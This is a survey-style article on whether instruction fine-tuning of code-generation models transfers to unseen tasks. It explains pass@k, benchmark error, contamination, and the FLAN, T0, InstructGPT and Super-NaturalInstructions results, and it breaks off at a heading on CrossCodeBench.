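# Whether instruction fine-tuning transfers to unseen tasks in code-generation models

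## Instruction fine-tuning and how transfer to unseen coding tasks is measured

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model further on natural-language requests paired with good responses. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. For models that write code, the requests are programming tasks, such as writing a function, explaining an error message or translating a file from Java to Python. No training set can cover every task a programmer might request, so much of the method's practical value depends on transfer, which means a change in a model's score on one task caused by fine-tuning on other tasks.

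For text tasks, the evidence for transfer dates from 2021, when Google researchers fine-tuned a model named FLAN on many kinds of language task and found that it improved on kinds they had left out. Transfer is harder to establish for code than it seems, because a fine-tuned model's score on a new coding task can rise for several reasons. Training on other coding tasks can improve its programming ability, but the score can also rise because the tuning data contained copies of the test problems, because the model learned to put its answer where the grading script reads it, or by chance.

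### How a code model is made

Developers build a code model in stages. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, covers them in the order of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in an enormous quantity of text and code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, the OpenAI model whose production version powered the first GitHub Copilot. OpenAI took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained them on a further 100 billion tokens of Python from public GitHub repositories. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

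A model in this state is a base model. It has been trained on a large amount of code, but it only continues the text it is given. Given the request "write a function that doubles a number", it may well produce another exercise of the same kind, because lists of exercises are common in its training data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that by training the model to reproduce given responses. A minimal training example has the request "Write the body of a Python function double(x) that returns twice its argument" and the response `return x * 2`. During training the model reads the request and assigns a probability to each token of the response in turn, given everything before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

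```
L = -(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_(t-1))
```

Here x is the request, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the response, and the sum runs over the response only. The tokens of the request usually add nothing to the loss, since the aim is to teach the model to answer requests and not to write them. With invented probabilities the calculation looks like this:

| Response token | Probability the model gives it | Negative logarithm |
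|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| `x` | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| `*` | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| `2` | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The average is 0.28. Training shifts the model's weights slightly to lower that number, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Because the model uses the same weights to answer every other request, a change that helps with `double(x)` can also raise its score on another task, which is called transfer, or lower it, which is called negative transfer.

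The third row of the table shows a weakness of SFT for code. Suppose the model gave the other half of its probability to `+`, which would lead to `return x + x`. That program is just as good, but the loss is the same as if the token led to a wrong program. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this problem. The model writes several attempts, a program runs each one against tests, and each attempt gets a reward, such as the share of tests it passed. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored better than the others, however they are written.

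Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Codex further on correctly implemented standalone functions. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the test problems, a gain of 8.9 points. The problems were new to the model, but they also asked for standalone Python functions, so the gain is weak evidence about transfer to a different kind of task, such as bug repair in Java.

### What "unseen" can mean

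An unseen task is one that researchers left out of fine-tuning, but how much they leave out varies widely between papers. The table orders these omissions roughly by how far the unseen tasks are from the fine-tuning tasks.

| What is new at test time | Example of the fine-tuning data | Example of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Short Python exercises | Other exercises from the same collection |
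| Dataset or repository | Bug fixes in Django, a web framework | Bug fixes in SymPy, an algebra library |
| Programming language | Writing functions in Python | Writing functions in Rust |
| Task category | Writing functions from a description | Infilling: writing a missing piece of code given what comes before and after it |
| Output type | Tasks whose answer is always code | Describing in an English sentence what a function does |
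| Harness | Sessions in which the model edits files with a dedicated tool | The same kind of bug, with only a command line to work from |

The last row concerns coding agents, models that work on a code repository over many steps by running commands and editing files. The harness is the program around such an agent that sets its tools, its prompts and the loop in which it acts. Placing a new harness at the far end is debatable, because the programming problem stays the same, but the change can affect results a great deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in a harness named R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the problems there and 31.4% in nano-agent, a bare harness that the researchers wrote themselves and that no model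 could have been trained in. Devstral-2, another model tuned for agent work, did better in nano-agent, solving 63.5% of the problems there and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Because changing only the harness can shift a model's score by almost 29 points, a comparison between a tuned agent and its base model has to use the same harness for both.

The table also measures distance only from the fine-tuning data, not from the pretraining data. Pretraining data from GitHub includes bug fixes, translations between languages and comments that describe functions, so hardly any common coding task is strictly new to the model. Chen and colleagues wrote their test problems by hand because they knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. When fine-tuning on one task raises the score on another, it may have taught the model something new or brought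 out an ability the model already had from pretraining, and the score alone is seldom enough to tell which. The difference may not matter to a user, but it affects how widely the gain will extend, since fine-tuning cannot bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

### Scoring code

Exact match, the strictest way to grade an answer, gives a point only if the output is identical to a reference answer. It suits tasks with one right output, such as naming a category of bug. It is far too strict for programs because it rejects correct code that is written differently from the reference, as in the earlier `return x + x` example.

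Researchers borrowed less strict measures from machine translation. BLEU is based on the share of short word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. If the reference is again `return x * 2`, the correct answer `return x + x` shares two of its four tokens with it in order, `return` and `x`, and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.5. The wrong answer `return x * 3` shares three of four and gets 0.75, because a single wrong character can break a program but has little effect on an overlap score.

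The same thing happens on real model output. Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs written for the same problems, and the two distributions overlapped so much that a higher score did not guarantee a working program. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports correlations of about 0.26 to 0.51 between ROUGE-L and whether a program passes its tests, across four programming languages. In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues tested how large a score difference has to be to matter by having working developers grade generated snippets for usefulness from 0 to 4. For Python one-liners, when two models' scores were less than five points apart, none of six overlap measures matched the developers' view of which model was better with 95% certainty. Two points were enough for a more rigid kind of program, descriptions of cards in the game Hearthstone.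 These results matter for the older transfer experiments, which often measure gains by overlap.

Running the code is better where tests exist. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests; pass@1 is simply the share of problems solved on a single attempt. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator draws n attempts from the model, counts the c that pass, and computes

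```
pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With five attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For pass@2 there are ten possible pairs of attempts, three of them made up of failures only, which gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

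Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut of calculating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate of 0.4, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased. A small example shows that it gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and we draw two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, averaging 0.625, while the formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, averaging exactly 0.75. The shortcut's average is too low because it can count the same failed attempt twice.

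Larger values of k are useful for studying transfer because they show what a model can do at all, rather than what it does reliably. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. If fine-tuning raises pass@1 on an unseen task but leaves pass@100 unchanged, the model has most likely become more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so comparing two models at one fixed temperature may favour one of them by accident.

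### What to compare a score with

To tell whether fine-tuning helped on an unseen task, researchers need to compare the tuned model's score with the base model's score on the same task, using the same prompt and grading. Fine-tuned models are normally tested zero-shot, with an instruction but no worked examples, which is where base models are weakest. It is fairer to also test the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Without that comparison, researchers may credit fine-tuning with a gain that three examples would have produced.

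Some tasks also allow high scores without a model. In bug repair, the faulty program and the corrected one are often nearly the same text. If the right answer is `return x * 2`, submitting the faulty `return x * 3` unchanged gets a ROUGE-L of 0.75. Copying the input is therefore a baseline that a model has to beat on such tasks, and it is a demanding one on CrossCodeBench, a 2023 collection of code tasks for testing transfer. Tests that run the code avoid this problem, since a program that still has its bug fails.

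In-domain training supplies the upper yardstick: the same base model, fine-tuned on the test task itself. It shows how much of the missing performance fine-tuning could supply if the right data were to hand. With all three numbers one can express transfer as a share of the gap closed:

```
share of gap closed = (transfer score - baseline score) / (in-domain score - baseline score)
```

Suppose the base model scores 20%, the model tuned on other tasks 32%, and the model with in-domain training 50%. Transfer has closed 12 of the 30 points between the base model and the in-domain model, or 40% of the gap. But if copying the input would have scored 30%, that is the right baseline, and transfer has closed only 2 of 20 points, or 10%. The choice of baseline can therefore affect the measured transfer more than the choice of training method does.

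A negative value means negative transfer. A value above 100% is possible because training on a large, varied set of other tasks may beat in-domain training on a few hundred examples. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the baseline and in-domain scores is narrow. With a baseline of 40% and an in-domain score of 46%, a transfer score of 43% closes half the gap. A change of three points in the transfer score, which is well within the error of many coding benchmarks, would move that share to 0% or 100%.

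### What can mimic or hide transfer

That error comes first from the limited number of problems. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its pass rate is

```
SE = sqrt(p(1-p)/n)
```

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. The formula treats the problems as a random draw from all the problems that might have been in the test. When two models each have an error of this size, the error of the difference between them is larger by a factor of about 1.4. For the three benchmarks that come up most often in this field, with a model that solves half the problems, the figures in percentage points are:

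| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error | Smallest clear difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, release 6 | 1,055 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Many published gains would fail that standard. However, the last column is too pessimistic for transfer experiments, because its figures are calculated as if the two models had been tested on different problems. A base model and its tuned version are tested on the same problems and mostly struggle with the same ones, so an evaluator can compare them problem by problem and cancel much of the variation. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect for HumanEval. Pairing the problems reduces the smallest clear difference from 11 points to about 8, and combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to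 between 2 and 4. Codex-S's gain of 8.9 points fails the unpaired test but should pass the one that combines pairing and averaging, because Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem.

Averaging helps because the model's own answers also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues isolated this variation by running each agent ten times on the same 500 problems. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not help. In one case, two runs of the same model produced 93 identical tokens, then differed slightly in wording. That difference led one run to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the problem. They calculated that, with typical variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement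 and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Evaluators have normally run each agent only once, which is not enough to support a claim of two or three points of transfer.

Two other sources of error are easy to overlook. The first is randomness in fine-tuning, which comes from the order of the examples and the starting seed. A researcher who tunes only one model on each dataset cannot tell how much of the difference between the models comes from the data. The second is that related test problems provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In Miller's example, school mathematics questions were translated into many languages, and the correct standard error was nearly twice the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Coding benchmarks that repeat the same problems in several programming languages have the same structure, and their error bars are often too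 narrow.

Output format shifts scores systematically. A base model that has written a correct function tends to keep generating text, so Chen and colleagues cut off Codex's output whenever it began a new function, class or print statement. Without this truncation, a base model fails tests on problems it can solve, and any fine-tuning that teaches it to stop after answering looks like a gain in programming ability. Format can also lower a tuned model's score, when the model wraps its code in explanation and the grading script tries to run the explanation.

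A better output format counts as transfer by the definition above, and it is useful to users. But a few lines of post-processing could have achieved the same gain, and there is no reason to expect it to grow with harder problems. Researchers can check for this effect by counting how many outputs are valid programs and comparing the models on those alone. For agents, the harness can affect scores in a similar way, and its settings change over time. The research institute Epoch AI posts its own runs of the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which notes that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade of the harness, the test environments and the token limits. Comparing a base model's score from before that date with a tuned model's score from after it would therefore show transfer even if fine-tuning had no effect.

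Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in training data, has done the most damage to this literature. In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) suspected contamination because models tuned on certain popular instruction datasets did very well on HumanEval but unremarkably on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are newer. For each HumanEval problem, they found the training example that contained the largest share of the problem's word sequences, then averaged those shares into a leakage index. The index was around 5% for most datasets, but 30.5% for Code-Feedback and 43.2% for Magicoder-Evol-Instruct. They then tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on each dataset with and without the contaminated examples.

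| Dataset | Leakage index, before and after | Examples removed | HumanEval pass@1, before and after | LiveCodeBench pass@1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Feedback | 30.5 → 4.6 | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2 → 4.9 | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9 → 4.8 | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

The Code-Feedback row shows the pattern one would expect from leaked test problems: removing a small part of the data lowers the HumanEval score by 7.3 points but doesn't lower the score on newer problems. The other two rows are less clear. Their LiveCodeBench scores fell by about as many points as their HumanEval scores, which suggests that the cleaning also removed some generally useful examples, or that the changes are noise. Even the 7.3-point drop is slightly too small to be statistically significant in a paired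 test on 164 problems with one answer each. The overlap itself is stronger evidence, as are the training examples that Wang and colleagues found to be almost identical to HumanEval problems. They suspected that some leaked material had survived the cleaning.

Later teams have generally filtered their data more carefully, but such leaks affect how results from 2023 and 2024 should be read. If a fine-tuning dataset contains leaked test problems, the model has trained on the test that was supposed to be new to it. Contamination in pretraining partly cancels out when the base and tuned models are compared, because both share it. But if the base model already remembers most of the answers, fine-tuning has little room to improve the score, and real transfer goes undetected.

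### The benchmarks and their present standing

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and has 7.7 tests on average. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) reports that current models score above 90% and treats such scores as suspect because of contamination. HumanEval no longer separates the best models, but it could still separate the small and older models used in many transfer experiments, provided their tuning data were uncontaminated.

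*LiveCodeBench* (2024) was designed to avoid contamination. It continually collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their publication dates, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ended. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Any of these problems could therefore have been seen by a model whose training data run past April 2025. Scores are also close to the maximum. On September 1, 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, stood at 90.52%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark.

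SWE-bench Verified is the main test for coding agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a change counts only if it passes the tests that the original code failed and breaks none that the original code passed.

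OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the help of software engineers who screened the problems, abandoned it in February 2026 for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. One set of tests, for example, imports a function named `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain issues or their official fixes from memory, and that Gemini could do so from the problem's ID alone. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

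OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement at the time. Later in 2026, the company estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public part of the benchmark had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

These faults affect studies of transfer differently from rankings of the newest models. Tests that reject correct repairs lower the scores of both the base model and the tuned model, which shrinks the difference between them but does not create one. Memorized fixes are more worrying. Fine-tuning on trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps, could make a model better at reproducing fixes it has memorized, which would raise its score even if it were no better at repair. OpenAI checked only frontier models for memorization. It is less certain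 how much the smaller open models used in most transfer experiments have memorized, which is one reason to test a tuned agent on tasks outside the benchmark, as one group has done with other tasks from the Django project.

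## FLAN and its successors on text tasks

The claim that instruction fine-tuning transfers to unseen tasks comes from work on text published between 2021 and 2023, which shows very little about code. Neither FLAN nor T0, the two models that established the claim, was tuned or tested on coding tasks. OpenAI said in 2022 that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, but it gave an example and no measurement. The text experiments set the pattern for later work on code. They also started a dispute over whether tuned models learn to follow instructions or mostly learn what an answer should look like.

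### How FLAN held tasks out

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters whose pretraining data included web pages with computer code. They grouped 62 public text datasets into twelve clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn a raw example into a request. For instance, a translation pair becomes a request to translate "The dog runs" into French, with the French sentence as the response. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

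To test transfer to a new task category, Wei and colleagues left the whole category, which they called a cluster, out of training. Some earlier researchers had counted a dataset as unseen if only that dataset was left out. When testing inference, Wei and colleagues also left out the paraphrase datasets, because recognizing a paraphrase is so similar to inference. Each test cluster needed its own tuned model, and "FLAN" is the name for all of them.

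FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in either model's prompt, although GPT-3 is larger, at 175 billion parameters. That result made the method famous, but it is weak evidence of transfer. The two models had different pretraining, and the count uses whichever FLAN template did best on separate development data. The comparison with LaMDA-PT says more about tuning. These are five of the datasets, with FLAN's scores averaged over its templates:

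| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14, French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI R1, inference | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On translation, trivia and sentiment, FLAN's large lead over the base model disappeared once the base model got a few examples in its prompt. Tuning on other tasks helped about as much as five or ten examples of the right task. Tuning saves users from writing those examples, but the result suggests that the base model could already do the task and only needed to be shown which task it was. On ANLI and StoryCloze, the examples helped much less, and FLAN kept a lead of more than eight points.

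FLAN also showed no consistent gain on tasks that ask for the end of a sentence or paragraph, beating LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such commonsense and coreference datasets. Wei and colleagues explain this by saying that pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, which makes an instruction largely redundant. On ReCoRD, another dataset of this kind, LaMDA-PT scored 87.6 with a worked example and FLAN scored 67.8 without one. Much of programming is also continuation, so by this reasoning a base model should need instructions less on HumanEval, where it completes a function, than when asked to explain or repair code.

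### What FLAN's gains depended on

To test the effect of the number of training clusters, Wei and colleagues held out inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, then tuned on between one and seven of the other clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They always added the clusters in the same order, largest first, so the experiment does not show which clusters mattered most. In a related test, using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%, while using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. Later experiments, including some on code, have tested the variety of training data under tighter control.

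To test the effect of model size, Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved substantially on the held-out tasks, but the three smallest got worse (negative transfer). Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, but they did not test this. If tuning generally helps only above some threshold larger than 8 billion parameters, it would be unlikely to transfer in many code experiments, which use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

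The last ingredient was the instructions themselves, since training on many tasks at once might help without any instructions. The table gives average scores on four held-out clusters:

| Prompt during tuning | Prompt during the test | Average | Inference | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and input | Instruction and input | 55.2 | 56.2 | 30.7 |
| Input only | Instruction and input | 37.3 | 50.5 | 15.0 |
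| Name of task and dataset, then input | Instruction and input | 46.6 | 52.8 | 25.9 |
| Name of task and dataset, then input | Name of task and dataset, then input | 47.0 | 60.2 | 21.9 |

The drop from 55.2 to 37.3 exaggerates the value of instructions, because the model tuned on bare inputs had not seen instructions before the test, so both the prompt format and the task were unfamiliar. The bottom row is the fairer comparison because the prompts match, and it shows an advantage of about eight points for instructions. On inference tasks the short names did better than instructions, although Wei and colleagues attribute most of that difference to one dataset with only 56 test examples.

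### T0 and the question of size

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) published a similar experiment, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, a month after FLAN. Their model, T0, starts from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an open Google model. They held out four types of task at once: inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 outperformed its untuned base on all eleven held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine, despite being about a sixteenth of its size. They kept only English datasets, which also excluded programming languages.

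T0's results contradict FLAN's on model size, because Sanh and colleagues saw gains on held-out tasks even with a 3-billion-parameter version. They suggested that the difference might come from the base models, since T0's T5 first learns to fill in missing text while FLAN's LaMDA-PT only learns to continue it, or from T0's longer and more varied prompts. They did not test either reason separately. FLAN's size threshold is probably specific to its set-up, and a small code model may gain or lose depending on how its developers pretrained and tuned it.

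### InstructGPT's example about code

OpenAI built InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 on responses written by contractors, then using reinforcement learning to favour the outputs that contractors preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe code as "a tiny minority" of the tuning data. But InstructGPT could summarize code and answer questions about it, which they took as a sign that it had generalized following instructions.

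The support for this is thin. Ouyang and colleagues write, "We do not track these behaviors quantitatively," and they print one question about code, which asks the purpose of a list named `C` in a function that computes binomial coefficients. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, as if it were continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT explained in prose that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function goes through the values of `n` and `r`. Ouyang and colleagues note that this isn't quite correct, presumably because `n` and `r` never change while the function runs. They chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour but did not select among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time.

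So the example shows the tuned model doing more reliably what its base model could already do. It concerns explaining code, and Ouyang and colleagues make no comparable claim about writing it. The tuning data also contained a small amount of code, so code was not strictly an unseen task.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 datasets and had contractors judge the results on requests from OpenAI's customers. Both tuned models did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what customers ask for: only about 18% of requests are for classification and question answering, while about 57% are for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Doing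 well on held-out academic datasets had not prepared the models for such different requests.

### Super-NaturalInstructions and the gap to direct training

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of the early experiments. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, they gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors, each task with a written definition and worked examples. They held out twelve types containing 154 text tasks, such as correcting grammar or completing word analogies. Of these tasks, 119 were in English. To prevent leaks, they also removed any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for tuning. The model they tuned on these, Tk-Instruct, is also based on T5.

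Every prompt in the main comparison contained the task definition and two worked examples, so unlike FLAN's tests it was not zero-shot. The scores are ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap:

| Method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, untuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45.0 |
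| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, 11 billion, tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

This is one of the few early studies that also trained a model on the test tasks. That model scored 44.1 points above the untuned T5, and tuning on other tasks gained 31.8 of those points, or 72%. The untuned T5 is a weak starting point, though, since it scored less than two points above a method that copies an answer from the prompt without using the question.

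Wang and colleagues also found that the variety of training tasks mattered far more than the number of examples per task. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, while adding examples stopped helping at about 64 per task. A 770-million-parameter model tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128 tasks, at 48.4. Results improved with model size even among the smallest versions of T5, with no sign of FLAN's threshold. CrossCodeBench later tested Tk-Instruct on coding tasks.

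T0 had beaten its untuned base on every held-out dataset in its own test, but here it led the same kind of base model by only two points. Wang and colleagues suspected the style of the prompts, since T0 had trained on short requests and this test used long definitions followed by examples. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that only 65% of T0's outputs on classification tasks were permitted labels. When they forced the model to choose among the labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51% and its overall ROUGE-L from 32.3 to 40.7. T0 evidently had more ability than its score showed, but it had not learned the answer format that this test required.

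### The objection that models learn the format

A model can gain as much by getting the format right as another loses by getting it wrong, whether or not it has become any better at the task. This was Kung and Peng's main objection to the early results. They tested it by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks whose instructions they had damaged.

In one experiment, they stripped the task definitions. One original definition explains that the model will see a short story with two possible middle sentences and must pick the one that makes the story incoherent. The stripped version reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that call for free text, they deleted the definition entirely. Models tuned and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models given the originals, with either 10 or 800 training examples per task. In the other experiment,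 they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the models trained on correct worked examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng then measured how far format alone could take a model on classification tasks:

| Method | Outputs that are permitted labels | Correct answers |
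|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on 200 examples per task | – | 52% |

Tuning on a single example per task taught the model to answer with a valid label, but its accuracy only matched random guessing. The model tuned on 200 examples per task scored 39 points higher than the untuned model, but guessing randomly among the valid labels would have scored 30 points higher. Most of the apparent transfer therefore disappears when random guessing is the baseline, as it should be on these tasks.

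Kung and Peng's results with damaged instructions are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the experiments never removed all the useful information at once. The models with stripped definitions still had two correct worked examples in every prompt, from which they could infer the task, and the models with misleading examples still had the full definition. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.2 when its prompts contained only a short name for the task, 45.0 with the definition alone, 49.3 with two examples alone and 54.3 with both. Replacing the name with a definition thus raised the score by about 24 points, but adding a definition to two examples raised it by only five. This explains much of the apparent conflict between Kung and Peng's results and FLAN's, because FLAN's prompts had no examples and the instruction was often the only clue to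 the task.

Stronger models also did better than the objection predicts. Kung and Peng tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the same data, and it answered 59.2% of the classification questions correctly with full definitions and 56.6% with stripped ones. The definitions again made little difference, but knowledge of the labels cannot explain why both scores are about 14 points or more above random guessing. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied requests, lost 9.6 points on free-text tasks when Kung and Peng stripped the definitions at test time, so it was clearly using them. They tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters and none trained on human preferences, and they acknowledge that base models may already understand instructions to some degree.

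The objection applies to some code tasks more than others. If a model must say whether a function contains a bug, it can go from near zero to 50% just by learning to reply "yes" or "no", without learning anything about bugs. Guessing barely helps a model that must write the function, because random text almost never passes a test suite. Better formatting can still raise its score, but only on problems it could already solve.

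### Later tests of the objection

The strongest support since 2023 comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), in which Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without showing it the corresponding requests. A language model then judged its answers to new requests against those of a normally tuned model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned model won 43% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned base model.

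Their explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable responses but gives each good response too low a probability to generate it. The base model gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to a different request 80% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. Tuning on a single narrow task could also bring out some general instruction following. A model tuned only on short Python exercises won 17% of its comparisons on general requests and one tuned on poems won 23%, while a model tuned on chess games did no better than the base model. These win rates measure how good an answer looks to a judge, which is a looser standard than accuracy on a held-out task, but they suggest that much of what tuning adds is access to abilities from pretraining.

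Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, came closer to repeating Kung and Peng's approach on recent models. They tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples, some from Super-NaturalInstructions, and damaged between none and all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The results for Llama-3.1 8B on three standard tests, with the test prompts left intact, were:

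| Model | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Tuned on intact instructions | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| Tuned on damaged instructions only | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

Damaging the instructions did not lower scores, but this does not confirm the objection on newer and larger models. Tuning on intact instructions had barely changed the scores either, so the experiment cannot show what the gain from tuning depends on. The three-point difference on BBH is not a trend, since models tuned with half or three quarters of the instructions damaged scored about 63. The damage was also milder than in Kung and Peng, which removed the meaning of the instructions. Most of the methods here changed about a quarter of the words, which usually leaves a request understandable.

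Format still matters for recent models at test time. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models become significantly less accurate on multiple-choice tests when only the style of the answer labels changes, for example from letters to Roman numerals. However, *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which tuning went deeper than output format and changed how a model's attention picks out the relevant parts of an instruction. None of these studies repeats Kung and Peng's comparison on held-out task categories with a model above 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much of the early gain would remain at that scale.

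## CrossCodeBench and its held-out code tasks

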